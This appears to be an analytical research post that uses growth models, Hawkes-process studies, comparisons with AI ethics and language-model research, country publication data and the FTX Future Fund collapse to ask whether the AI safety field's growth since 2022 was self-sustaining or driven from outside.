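| Explanation | r | Outside inflow in each year | Size one year after the inflow stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 0.4 | none | 1,537 |
| Outside inflow only | 0 | 160, 224, 314 | 1,098 |
| Equal parts of both | 0.2 | 80, 112, 157 | 1,317 |

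In the mixed history, the 400 researchers of 2022 bring in 80 people and another 80 arrive from outside, which makes 560. Those 560 bring in 112, another 112 arrive from outside, and the field reaches 784. All three histories match the path except for rounding, but they would diverge if the outside inflow stopped. Five years later, the field would have about 5,900 people in the feedback history, 2,730 in the mixed one and still 1,098 in the one with outside inflow only.

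A better statistical method wouldn't help, because the path contains only three yearly changes and the explanation has four unknowns, r and the inflow for each year. For any value of r, even a negative one, some set of inflows produces the same path. If a tenth of researchers left each year and nobody recruited a replacement, inflows of 200, 280 and 392 would still produce that path, and the field would shrink to about 988 researchers in the year after the inflows stopped.

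Only the endpoints are estimates. The two middle figures assume steady growth, and the field could instead have had 450 people in 2023 and 900 in 2024. If anyone had observed the smooth path, it would favor the feedback history, which needs only one number to explain it, while outside inflows would have had to grow by exactly 40% a year by coincidence. But outside drivers can also grow by a steady percentage. If safety research had drawn a fixed share of a steadily growing AI workforce, for example, its headcount would have compounded in the same way without any feedback of its own.

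If the outside inflow were the same every year, we could calculate r from the curve. The field's yearly gain rises from 160 to 224 as its size grows from 400 to 560, so r would be 64/160, or 0.4. But a constant inflow is hard to believe for a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, three governments opened safety bodies and the largest donor greatly increased its spending.

### Events that trigger further events

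Dated events contain more information than yearly totals. The usual tool for analysing them is the Hawkes process, a model that the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. In this model, some events arrive at random from outside, and every event, whatever its origin, raises the chance of further events for a while. Seismologists use the model for earthquakes and their aftershocks, and others have applied it to stock market trades, crime and social media posts. In AI safety, an event could be one person joining the field.

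The model's main number is the branching ratio, n, the average number of further events that one event triggers directly. Filimonov, Wheatley and Sornette (2018), in *Effective measure of endogeneity for the Autoregressive Conditional Duration point processes*, show how it relates to the share of activity that comes from feedback. If outside events arrive at a rate μ, they trigger further events at a rate μn, which trigger others at a rate μn², and so on. When n is below 1, the sum is

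μ + μn + μn² + … = μ / (1 − n)

and the triggered events make up a proportion n of the total. With a branching ratio of 0.8, for example, 100 outside events lead to 500 events altogether, 400 of them triggered. This relation holds only if the outside rate is constant.

When the value is below 1, every chain of events eventually dies out, and activity continues only because new outside events keep arriving. Above 1, a chain can keep growing without them. The value 1 is called critical, and an estimate close to it seems to show that a system runs almost entirely on its own activity. For AI safety, such an estimate would strongly support the view that the field now drives its own growth.

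### Feedback that wasn't there

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, showed that an estimate near 1 can easily arise by mistake. They were disputing Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud's claim that financial markets had operated close to the critical value for decades.

They took the number of price changes on each trading day from 1998 to 2012 in a contract that tracks the American stock market. For each day, they generated that many events on average, at random times and at a steady rate, so no event triggered any other and the true branching ratio was zero. They then joined the days into two-month stretches, as their opponents had done with the real data, and fitted a Hawkes process. The estimated ratio stayed around 1 for almost the whole period. When they left out days on which trading stopped early,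 the estimates were still above 0.8.

The error arose because the outside rate changed from day to day, while the fitted model assumed it was constant. Busy days put many events close together. With a constant outside rate, only the triggering part of the model can account for this bunching, so the estimated ratio goes up. The standard check of model fit did not detect the problem.

Small shifts in the outside rate are enough to inflate the estimate of feedback. In another simulation, Filimonov and Sornette joined two stretches of data that both had a true ratio of 0.5. The estimate was 0.9 when the outside rate differed by 40% between the two stretches, and 1 when it differed by 60%. If new models and public attention caused even a modest part of the 2024 jump in safety papers, a fit that assumes a constant outside rate would exaggerate the feedback.

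The same paper gives a real example that resembles the release of ChatGPT. On 18 September 2007, the Federal Reserve announced an interest rate of 4.75% when investors had expected 5%, and trading jumped within moments. The cause was plainly outside the market. But the method that Filimonov and Sornette were criticising removed only the average daily pattern of trading and treated any remaining rise as internal, so it attributed much of the jump to traders reacting to one another.

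An analyst can also underestimate feedback by assuming an outside rate that closely follows total activity. Little activity is then left to attribute to feedback, and the estimated ratio falls towards zero. Someone who credited ChatGPT with every safety paper above the 2022 trend would make this mistake.

Filimonov and Sornette had a stake in the dispute, since their estimates for these markets were lower, at 0.7 to 0.8. But the simulations don't depend on who was right about markets, because the true ratio was known in advance.

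### Letting both explanations compete

The obvious remedy is to let the outside rate vary in the model too. Koyama and Shinomoto (2020) did this in *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors* and worked out when the method fails. It separates outside changes from feedback well if outside conditions change slowly compared with the time one event takes to trigger another. If both happen at about the same speed, the method detects only feedback and misses the outside changes. If outside conditions change faster than that, it may detect only outside changes.

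Their real example was a set of more than 220,000 Reddit comments about the coronavirus, posted over a month in early 2020. They estimated the outside influence from the timing of the comments alone, and the estimate closely matched the rate of first comments on new posts, which were probably reactions to the news. The estimated branching ratio was 0.84 in one week and 0.81 in another. The method worked because people usually reply within about half an hour, while the flow of news changes more slowly.

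AI safety has no such gap in timing. A new researcher may need a year or more before mentoring anybody, and a paper takes about a year to appear at a conference. Outside events came on a similar timescale, with about a year and a half between ChatGPT and the opening of the last of the three government bodies. The method could therefore easily attribute all the growth to feedback, whatever the real mix of causes was.

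*Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) offers a fairer test, which compares four explanations of a burst of activity: nothing unusual happened, feedback became stronger for a while, the outside rate rose for a while, or both changed. The feedback and outside explanations have the same number of adjustable quantities, so neither can fit better just by being more flexible. The test selects the explanation that fits best after a penalty for complexity.

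Sornette tried the test on simulated records with known causes. When he allowed only the feedback explanation, it detected 78% of genuine feedback bursts and wrongly reported one in 2.5% of records where the outside rate had risen fivefold. Adding the outside explanation cut false alarms to 0.5%, but detection fell to 71%, and the test misclassified 12.5% of genuine bursts as outside surges.

These good results depend on knowing roughly how long an event keeps triggering others, which Sornette calls the memory time. When he set it at twice its true value and allowed only the feedback explanation, false alarms rose from 4% to 34%, because the fit linked outside events to unrelated earlier ones. Estimating the memory time from the data brought false alarms back down, but the test then missed more real bursts.

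The branching ratio implied by a given growth rate also depends on the memory time. For the simplest kind of Hawkes process, in which an event's influence fades exponentially, Sornette gives the branching ratio during a period of feedback-driven growth as 1 + (growth rate × memory time). Growth of 40% a year is a continuous rate of about 0.34. The branching ratio would then be about 2 if researchers went on bringing in others for three years on average, and about 4.4 if they did so for ten. So even knowing that feedback caused all of the growth wouldn't be enough to work out the branching ratio from the curve.

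Sornette also states that when the outside rate varies on the same timescale as the triggering, the data can't distinguish outside events from internal feedback, and only information from elsewhere can. Koyama and Shinomoto reached the same conclusion with a different method, which is reassuring because Sornette co-authored all the other Hawkes studies described here.

### Why yearly headcounts are much poorer data

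AI safety gained roughly 700 people between 2022 and 2025, and a typical simulated record for the burst in Sornette's main test had about 750 events, so the number of people isn't the main difficulty. If somebody had a list of the dates on which those people joined, the test might be worth trying.

Timing distinguishes triggered events from those with outside causes, but yearly totals leave out the dates. Triggered events follow others after a characteristic delay, while outside events don't depend on what came before. If a new institute hires 20 people in March and their work attracts 20 more in October, the yearly total is 40, the same as if the institute had hired all 40 in March. The staff record also has only two direct estimates of the field's size.

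Conference papers are more numerous, but their dates are nearly useless for this purpose because papers arrive in large batches at each submission deadline. Filimonov and Sornette studied a similar problem in trading records, where an exchange sends out trades in bundles. They simulated independent events, about seven a second, bundled them by the second, and then scattered each bundle over a much shorter interval. The estimated branching ratio was about 0.86, although the true value was zero. Safety papers written at different times but submitted at the same deadline would form similar false clusters.

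Better data can make it possible to tell the causes apart, as Sornette's main application shows. In 2015, one infected traveller brought the disease MERS to South Korea, where it spread mostly in hospitals. The record included the date of first symptoms for 135 cases. Other researchers had already estimated the usual delay between one person's symptoms and those of the people they infected, and there was no continuing inflow to account for because only one case was imported. Sornette estimated that the traveller had infected about 27 people, close to the 26 found by contact tracing.

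The equivalent of contact tracing in AI safety would be a record of who or what brought each newcomer into the field, and when. No such field-wide record seems to be public.

The outbreak also shows that a curve can keep rising after its cause has weakened. People whose symptoms began from 28 May onwards infected almost nobody, but the number of new cases kept rising until 1 June because earlier infections were still appearing as new cases. A fit with one constant branching ratio gave 1.77, which suggested that the disease was still spreading strongly. Delays in AI safety last months or years instead of days. People who entered training programmes in a good year will keep appearing in staff counts and author lists for some time, even if recruitment has since collapsed.

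### An S-curve or an unfinished year

A curve fit can depend heavily on its last point, as a disagreement about McAleese's chart of technical staff shows. McAleese found that steady exponential growth best fitted the years from 2010 to 2025. In a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one reader asked how confident he was, because the 2025 figures made the curves for staff and organisations look more like S-curves. McAleese replied that the curves flattened only because it was still September, so organisations founded later in the year were missing.

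McAleese's table lists 10 technical organisations founded in 2023, with 136 staff, 15 founded in 2024, with 83 staff, and five founded in 2025, with 24 staff. If new organisations had continued to open at the same pace until December, 2025 would have had about seven, with a little over 30 staff. By this rough estimate, the missing months explain only a small part of the slowdown.

But the slowdown may not be real either. The chart applies 2025 headcounts to earlier years, so it can show growth only from new organisations. If Anthropic had doubled its safety staff in 2025, the whole line would have moved up from 2021 onwards, and the last part would have looked just as flat. The newest organisations are also hard to count because they have had little time to hire or to appear in a web search. A later count would probably find more organisations founded in 2025.

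The last point on the curve differs between versions of the post. One gives 604 active technical staff for 2025 and another gives 620, partly because the second lists the organisation Apart Research twice. The difference of 16 is two-thirds of the combined staff of every technical organisation founded that year.

Longer extrapolations have also been inaccurate. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, about 20% below his new estimate of 604. Some of the gap must come from the new estimate's longer list of organisations, so the gap doesn't show that growth sped up.

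McAleese fitted a straight line to non-technical staff and an exponential curve to technical staff. In the growth model, a constant outside inflow with no feedback produces a straight line, while feedback alone produces an exponential. The fits are not enough to conclude that outside money built the policy side of the field and that technical research grew by itself. Governments did account for a large part of the new non-technical posts, but the straight line misses an acceleration around 2023 that McAleese himself points out, and both charts depend on the same treatment of headcounts.

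Even a confirmed S-curve wouldn't be enough to identify the cause. Growth from feedback flattens when a field runs out of suitable recruits or supervisors, and growth from a temporary outside surge flattens when the surge ends. With no feedback at all, successive inflows of 50, 300, 250 and 50 people would take a field from 400 people to 450, 750, 1,000 and 1,050, which is an S-curve.

### Measuring the outside driver

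Research on how doctors adopt new drugs had a similar problem. Coleman, Katz and Menzel's *Medical Innovation* followed doctors as they began to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline, and the case became a classic example of social contagion, in which people take up something new because others around them have. Contagion is a form of internal feedback, since each doctor who adopts a drug makes others more likely to adopt it.

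Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, reanalysed the data on the same doctors and compared two ways in which contagion might work. Doctors might settle their doubts by talking to colleagues, or they might do what seemed proper for someone in their position. He concluded that contagion was not the dominant factor in the spread of the drug.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) collected advertising figures that the original data lacked and added them to the analysis. The makers of tetracycline had marketed it aggressively, so doctors might have adopted it at about the same time because they were all seeing the same advertisements. Their paper, *Medical Innovation Revisited*, reports that the contagion effects disappeared once they controlled for marketing. The pattern of adoption was the same as before, but the conclusion changed because the analysis now included the outside driver.

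A later re-analysis disputed this conclusion. It grouped the doctors by city and by date, and found that the marketing result was misleading and that social networks did contribute to adoption. Measuring a driver gives researchers evidence on both causes, but they can still disagree about how to include the driver in the analysis.

Contagion does not always vanish when researchers control for marketing. It remained in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar et al., 2011), which also controlled for many other possible confounders. The effect varied with how heavily earlier adopters used the product and with whether the people they might influence saw themselves as opinion leaders. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of doctors in Manhattan, found that visits from salespeople and contagion both affected adoption.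 The social multiplier of marketing, which is the additional effect of doctors influencing one another, was about 11%, so feedback had a much smaller effect than the marketing that set it off.

The economist David Popp separated the two kinds of cause for inventions in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), using American patents from 1970 to 1994. Inventors might work on saving energy because it has become expensive, which is an outside driver, or because earlier inventions have given them more to build on, which is a kind of internal feedback. Popp measured the first with energy prices and the second with patent citations, which indicate how useful earlier inventions were to later ones. Both had strong positive effects on the number of new patents.

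Energy prices suit this purpose well because they rose steeply in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s. Popp could therefore observe patenting both as the outside driver strengthened and as it weakened.

The same exercise can be done roughly for AI safety. If the 135 government posts created between 2022 and 2025 were the field's only outside inflow and arrived evenly at 45 a year, growth from 400 to 1,098 people would require an r of about 0.32 instead of 0.40. With no further inflow, the field would reach about 1,450 people a year later.

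Donors pay for many of the roughly 300 posts at other organisations that opened after 2022. If all of these posts also count as outside inflow, the total is 435, or 145 a year. That lowers r to about 0.14, and the field would reach only about 1,255 people in the year after the inflow stopped.

So the estimate of internal feedback more than halves if an organisation that a former trainee founded with a donor's money is counted as outside inflow. The founder came from the field, but the salaries come from outside it. A fuller list of outside inflows would probably lower r again, because neither calculation includes hiring by the AI companies or academics whom ChatGPT drew into the subject. But counting all 135 government posts as inflow understates r, because some went to people already in the field.

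Better figures for each inflow would narrow the range, but researchers studying the growth of AI safety still wouldn't have the advantage that Popp had. Since 2022, AI models have kept improving while government budgets and philanthropic grants have mostly grown. Causes that rise together are hard to tell apart, even with accurate measurements of each.

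## Did safety outgrow fields exposed to the same events?

Comparing AI safety with a similar field might help separate outside causes from internal feedback, which the growth curve of AI safety alone can't do. Suppose the town with the new factory, where restaurants went from five to twenty, also has hairdressers. Factory workers need haircuts as well as lunch, so the growth in hairdressers gives a rough idea of how much the factory helps any local business. If hairdressers went from five to eight, the factory probably explains some of the new restaurants, and something particular to restaurants explains the rest.

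The hairdressers are a useful comparison group only if the factory affects them about as much as it affects the restaurants. They would be a poor guide if the factory had its own barber. They would also mislead if some had closed their shops to open cafés, because the restaurants would then look more exceptional than they were.

If AI safety outgrew a field exposed to the same new models and publicity, the difference could come from internal feedback. It could also have an outside cause, such as donors and governments funding safety but not the other field.

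### Machine learning as a whole

The ten conferences that Silva studied accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, or 2.9 times as many. Safety's share of those papers rose 13-fold over the same period. Multiplied together, these two increases account for the roughly 38-fold rise in the number of safety papers.

The percentage of added safety papers explained by conference growth depends on the calculation. If safety's share had stayed at its 2020 level, the larger conferences would have accepted about 99 safety papers in 2025, so conference growth would explain only 65 of the 1,248 added papers, or 5%. If the share had risen but the conferences had stayed the same size, there would have been about 442 safety papers, which leaves 840 of the added papers, or 67%, for conference growth to explain. Both calculations are correct because most of the added papers required both a higher safety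 share and larger conferences.

Logarithms avoid the problem by turning multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 2.9 is about 29% of the logarithm of 38, so conference growth accounts for 29% of the rise and the higher share for the other 71%. Conference growth accounts for 28% of the rise between 2020 and 2023 and 30% between 2023 and 2025, so the split barely changed after ChatGPT.

Machine learning as a whole is a weak comparison group, though. ChatGPT probably made the conferences bigger too, so the 29% may be partly an effect of the events under study. Work on language models also boomed while other subjects lost share, and any fashionable topic would have outgrown the conferences that published it. Safety's 13-fold gain in share shows that it was one of the fashionable topics, but not why it became one.

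### AI ethics at the same conferences

AI ethics is a closer match. It covers harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Silva used the same models to classify ethics and safety papers from the same conferences.

Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, a 3.8-fold increase, but stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers. Safety's share rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over the same period, overtaking ethics in 2025. If safety had grown only as fast as ethics, it would have had about 130 papers that year instead of 1,282.

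The gap is smaller when the count is less strict about papers that mention a concern only in passing. At the more lenient first stage of Silva's sorting, safety's share still grew roughly three times as much as that of ethics, compared with ten times on the strict count.

Ethics researchers also had the new models to study. In 2025, about 37 of the 69 ethics papers that focused on race dealt with language models or other generative AI, compared with one in 2020. The 2025 count is approximate because it comes from a keyword search. Race-focused papers nevertheless stayed at 5% to 7% of ethics research, and ethics as a whole gained little ground. These researchers seem to have turned to the new models without the field growing much faster as a result.

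Ethics did not receive the same funding, because the main donors and government institutes focused mostly on advanced AI. Most company safety frameworks, which list the dangers that should trigger action, concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva names only two, from NVIDIA and Cohere, that cover discrimination. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that only academics still gave much attention to ethics and bias in generative AI, while company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing.

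The publicity wasn't equal either, since the best-known public statement of 2023 was about extinction. Ethics is therefore a reasonable control for the arrival of chatbots as a research subject, but a poor one for funding and public alarm. The comparison suggests that new models alone would not have multiplied safety papers 38-fold, but it can't show whether the rest of the growth came from the field's own recruiting or from money that only safety received.

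Safety may also have grown partly by drawing resources away from ethics. Under what Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", a focus on catastrophic risk takes talent, funding and attention away from present harms. Their data on authors could support either side. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, which suggests few people crossed over. But about half of authors with more than one paper had used vocabulary from both fields, so many researchers could have moved without much difficulty.

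Even so, displacement can explain only a small part of the gap. If ethics had held 7% of accepted papers in 2025, the top of its range, it would have had about 1,410 papers, 200 more than it actually had. Even if all 200 went to safety instead, they would make up less than a sixth of that year's safety papers.

### The language-model boom

Most AI safety research, as Silva defines it, studies highly capable systems, which since 2022 have mostly been language models. The fairest comparison may therefore be with language model research in general.

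Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of them, about 12%, as safety and reliability research, a broad category that includes bias, privacy and ordinary performance tests. After adjusting for how many of each paper's authors worked at these institutions, they put the proportion at 12% for the universities and 16% for the companies.

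This is a single share for the whole period, so it can't show whether safety's share of generative-AI research grew. The sample is also poorly suited to studying the boom, because several of the institutions published less generative-AI research in 2024 than in 2023. The steepest fall was at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding findings for competitive reasons. Safety papers at Silva's conferences more than tripled in the same year.

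*LLLMs*, the survey of research on the weaknesses of language models, gives yearly figures. At its conferences, which mostly deal with language processing, language models' share of papers grew more than fivefold between 2022 and 2024. Safety's share at Silva's conferences grew 5.4-fold between the 2021–22 average and 2024. On the preprint server arXiv, the language-model share grew nearly eightfold by early 2025, while Silva's safety share grew 8.5-fold by the end of that year.

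These figures are very close, which suggests that safety mostly grew along with language-model research. If safety papers had stayed a fixed fraction of language-model papers, their share of machine learning would have risen by about this much. The match is partly luck, because the two sources cover different conferences and Silva's baseline contains only 126 safety papers. But the figures would have to be far off for the true values to be strong evidence that safety grew faster than language-model research.

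Research on the weaknesses of language models grew faster than language-model research as a whole. Such papers increased more than 12-fold at the survey's conferences and 28-fold on arXiv, and by early 2025 they made up over 30% of language-model papers. On arXiv, the mix of topics also shifted towards security and alignment, which are closer to safety, while at the conferences it stayed much the same.

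Many of these papers have little to do with safety, however, and some mention a weakness only to justify a new method. Annotators read a sample of 445 papers and found that 277 mentioned some limitation, 169 of them only briefly. Safety's share of language-model research may therefore have grown somewhat, though probably by much less than the 28-fold figure suggests.

The boom also helps explain safety's lead over ethics, part of which comes from how the two fields are defined. Before 2022, ethics researchers were already studying widely used systems, such as face recognition and health algorithms, so an ethics researcher who switched to chatbots stayed in ethics. But under Silva's rules, someone who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots moved into safety.

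The language-model boom will be a weaker explanation for safety's growth if safety's share of papers keeps rising after language models' share levels off. Language models already account for almost 80% of papers at the survey's conferences, so their share can't grow much further. At the three main machine-learning conferences, safety's share rose from 6.1% in 2025 to 8.3% in the 2026 data available so far. Matching figures for language models at those conferences would show whether safety has begun to outgrow them.

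### A forecast from before ChatGPT

An old forecast can also serve as a comparison, because it shows what somebody expected before the events. McAleese published *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* on 28 September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT's release. The 604 technical staff he later counted for 2025 seem to exceed his forecast of 484 by about a quarter.

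But the forecast started too low. McAleese's curve passed through about 200 technical researchers in 2022, although his own list for that year totaled 277. At the forecast's growth rate of 28% a year, 277 people would become 581 by 2025, and his rounded figure of 300 would become 629. The later count falls between the two. Measured from his 2022 list, technical staff therefore grew about as fast as McAleese had expected before ChatGPT.

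Changes to the list of organisations make even this result uncertain. Of the 277 people in 2022, 80 were in a category called "Other", which included independent researchers, trainees and doctoral students. The 2025 list includes almost nobody of this kind, which makes growth look slower. But it also includes about 140 people at older organisations that the first list missed, which makes growth look faster.

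The 21 organisations and research groups on the 2022 list had 197 technical staff between them. On the 2025 list, the same groups had about 203 or 233, depending on which of two entries for Apart Research is right. If they had grown by 28% a year, they would have reached 413. Anthropic grew from 15 to 40, but OpenAI shrank from 20 to 15, and three groups had closed or stopped their technical work.

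The individual figures are guesses, and some, such as the one for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, are probably too low. Even so, the established organisations grew far more slowly than the field. Nearly all the recorded growth came from organisations that were new or that McAleese hadn't previously found.

McAleese's forecast already included a good deal of outside influence. He expected growth to continue partly because funding would increase and because advances in AI would make the danger easier to imagine. Comparing the forecast with actual growth can therefore show only whether ChatGPT and its aftermath added something beyond the usual effect of progress in AI. For technical staff, there is little sign that they did.

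Safety papers increased far faster than staff, although McAleese had expected papers and posts to grow at the same rate as the number of researchers. People not included in the staff count must therefore have written most of the papers.

### Who wrote the added papers

McAleese guessed in a 2024 forum thread, *What happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, that safety research in universities was growing faster than the new organisations associated with effective altruism.

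The conference record supports him. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences had a link to a tracked safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. Papers without a link therefore made up 800 of the 945 added papers, or about 85%.

The search missed an estimated 10% of links, but correcting for this would lower the figure only to about 83%. The search also erred in the other direction by crediting universities and nonprofits too loosely. For example, it counted some papers as the work of Mila, a Montreal research institute, because a single co-author or mentor belonged to it.

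The more serious problem is that 2026 may be an unusual year. About 600 of the safety papers published since 2019 have a recorded link to the field's own institutions. Roughly 450 of these appeared before 2026, a third of the 1,330 safety papers from that period. The share fell to a sixth in 2026, a suspiciously large drop for one year, and the 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS. A cautious estimate is that between two-thirds and 85% of the growth came from researchers with no recorded link to those institutions.

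Defenders of internal feedback can reply that outsiders may build on insiders' tools and ideas. A doctoral student with no link to Anthropic or MATS can read their papers, download their software and work on a problem they defined. Feedback would then spread through papers and software, and a list of affiliations would not show it.

Citations give this reply some support. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities in the sample. The true gap is probably wider, because the data appear to omit the full version of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. The companies and universities rarely wrote papers together, so any influence must have come mainly through people reading papers or changing jobs.

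For this to explain all the outside growth, each added paper with a link would have to account for about 5.5 papers without one that would not otherwise exist. Citations can't establish that, since a researcher who switches to chatbots because everybody uses them will still cite the best-known work on chatbots, and reviewers will expect it. The most influential ideas also spread with the products. Far more people read about training models on human feedback after they saw what the method could do in ChatGPT.

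Insiders' ideas probably had their greatest effect on the choice of topic. Researchers would have moved to language models anyway, but without earlier work on alignment and interpretability, fewer might have studied how to control the models or understand their internal workings. That influence could be large even if it was not the main reason for the number of papers. A study of citations could test this by checking whether authors began citing safety research before or after they switched to language models.

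### Growth by country

If the field's own institutions drove its growth, research should have grown fastest where those institutions are. Most of the organisations on McAleese's list are American or British, and so are the largest donor and the best-funded government institute. But among the ten countries with the most AI safety articles, ETO found that growth was slowest in the United States and third slowest in Britain.

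| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019 to 2024 | Added articles a year by 2024, if growth was steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 960 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 1,670 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 320 |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 140 |
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,000 |

The last column corrects for the countries' very different starting points. India's growth rate is more than 20 times that of the United States, but the two countries added about the same number of articles. Germany, which has few dedicated safety organisations, slightly outpaced Britain on both measures.

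These figures need their own comparison group, because AI research as a whole was also shifting between countries. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) found that China's share of all AI publications rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57% to under 25%. Chinese research on almost any AI topic would therefore have outgrown American research.

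The institutional explanation fits the level of output better than it fits the growth. American authors contributed to 21% of the safety articles, nearly the combined US and EU share of all AI publications. China's 12% of safety articles is about a third of its share of all AI publications. The two databases count joint papers differently, which exaggerates the American lead, but an earlier edition of ETO's data also showed that Chinese authors were less prevalent in safety than in AI research overall.

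The country figures are less reliable than they look. In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, 30% of safety articles had American authors, compared with 21% in the data for 2019 to 2024. Moving the window by one year can't have caused that drop. Between the two editions, ETO changed how it recorded authors' affiliations and classified research fields. Some articles also have no country recorded.

Growth rates within one edition are more reliable, provided that the proportion of missing affiliations stayed about the same from year to year. If ETO had missed no American articles in 2019 but about a quarter of them in 2024, American growth would have matched Britain's. For American growth to have matched China's, ETO would have had to miss almost two-thirds of the 2024 articles, which is hard to believe. The American and British figures are too uncertain to rank against each other, but safety research,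 broadly defined, grew much faster in China than in the United States, which has the most safety organisations.

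## What happened when outside support was withdrawn?

The town whose restaurants multiplied after a factory opened would learn most about the cause if the factory closed. Restaurants that depended on its workers would shut, while those that drew diners from elsewhere would stay open. AI safety has lost some of its outside support several times since 2022. A large donor went bankrupt, OpenAI broke up two of its safety teams, two well-known institutes stopped their research, and the American and British governments changed the purpose of their institutes. Each loss should have slowed the field if outside demand drives its growth, but growth should have continued if the field sustains itself.

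Economists call this kind of test an event study. They take a series of measurements, find the date of a shock, and estimate what the series would have done without it, using the earlier trend or a comparison group. The effect is the gap between the two:

effect = actual value − expected value

In a classic 1969 study, Fama, Fisher, Jensen and Roll examined 940 share splits. They compared each company's monthly returns with what would be expected from the wider market's returns. Any single company might have had a good or bad month for unrelated reasons, but averaging over hundreds of companies largely cancelled out these effects.

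The method works best when the shock is sudden, because people who expect it adjust early. Nothing else that affects the series should happen at the same time, and there must be enough observations to tell an effect from ordinary variation. AI safety has a handful of shocks, yearly paper counts and only two direct estimates of staff.

The shock also has to be large to show up in staff counts. In the history with no internal feedback, about 440 people would have joined in the year after 2025 if outside inflow had kept growing at 40%. Losing a tenth of that inflow would leave the field 44 people smaller than expected. The 2025 count added about three times that many technical staff just by listing older organisations that the 2022 count had missed.

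### The FTX Future Fund

FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had opened that February to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund had planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year and had awarded $160 million by 1 September. When FTX failed, the fund's staff resigned and many grantees never received what the fund had promised.

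*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) listed 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 76 grants worth $20 million went to AI. This was a fairly small share of the total but a lot of money for AI safety. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per person per year, it would employ 100 people for a year, or a quarter of the field in 2022.

Most of the money didn't pay for posts of that kind, though. A single $5 million grant to the research company Ought, for an AI research assistant called Elicit, seems to make up a quarter of the AI total. Up to $490,000 paid for a nine-week summer programme on machine learning and safety for as many as 100 students. Sixty of the 76 AI grants came through regranting, in which the fund gave outsiders a budget to award, and about two-thirds of all regrants were for less than $50,000. The typical person who lost funding was probably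 a student or independent researcher on a small grant. The staff counts include few such people, so the counts would have changed little even if all of them had left the field.

FTX's largest contribution was a $500 million investment in Anthropic earlier in 2022. Anthropic kept that money when the bankruptcy administrators later sold FTX's shares to other investors.

Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, invited applications from Future Fund grantees within weeks. It said it would judge the applications by its usual standard of cost-effectiveness, which it expected to raise, and might reject a sizeable fraction. It eventually awarded $753,162 for career transitions to individuals who had lost FTX funding, not counting its support for organisations.

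The foundation also lost money. Berger (2023) wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that its available assets had lost almost half their value over 2022, partly because Meta's share price fell. Soon after FTX failed, the foundation paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism. Early in 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, announced that it was ending the pause and raising its bar for grants. He estimated that about 55% of its spending in these areas over the previous 18 months would have met the new bar.

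Karnofsky expected total giving to stay flat or rise after that, because so many good projects had lost their other funder. The foundation's giving to all causes rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, and Open Philanthropy later reported more than $750 million a year. Berger's account suggests that the stock market decline reduced funding for global health more than funding for AI. Charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell received $350 million in 2022 instead of the $500 million the foundation had tentatively planned.

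It could do this because it planned to spend its money over decades. Under Karnofsky's guideline for these areas, spending could roughly double before reaching a rate that would exhaust the available capital within about 20 years. A donor with that much room to increase its spending can replace the money lost when another donor fails, at least for a while. Continued growth after November 2022 is therefore weak evidence that the field could sustain itself, since one outside source of money had largely replaced another.

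Karnofsky also gave the growth of the AI alignment community as a reason for raising the bar. More people were competing for the same money, so it became harder to get a grant. This internal feedback works against growth, whereas trainees who go on to train others add to it.

The replacement wasn't immediate or complete, so the withdrawal might still have reduced growth somewhere in the record. The founding dates in the 2025 staff count come closest to showing this. With one duplicate removed, the count lists 14 technical organisations founded in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. The outside-driver explanation predicts a dip in the year after the collapse, but this one could also be chance. If foundings were random events averaging 12 a year, two successive years would differ by four or more nearly half the time. Non-technical foundings rose from four in 2022 to seven in 2023, although two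 of the seven were government institutes.

The list may also understate the damage, because its compiler searched in 2025, mostly for organisations that still existed. A small group that ran out of money in early 2023 would have left little for a web search to find.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy, and this timing is the worst problem for an event study. The number of safety papers more than doubled in 2023 and more than tripled in 2024, but nobody can tell from the totals how many there would have been without the bankruptcy. Because the two shocks pushed in opposite directions, growth after November 2022 is compatible with a large loss from FTX, a small one or none.

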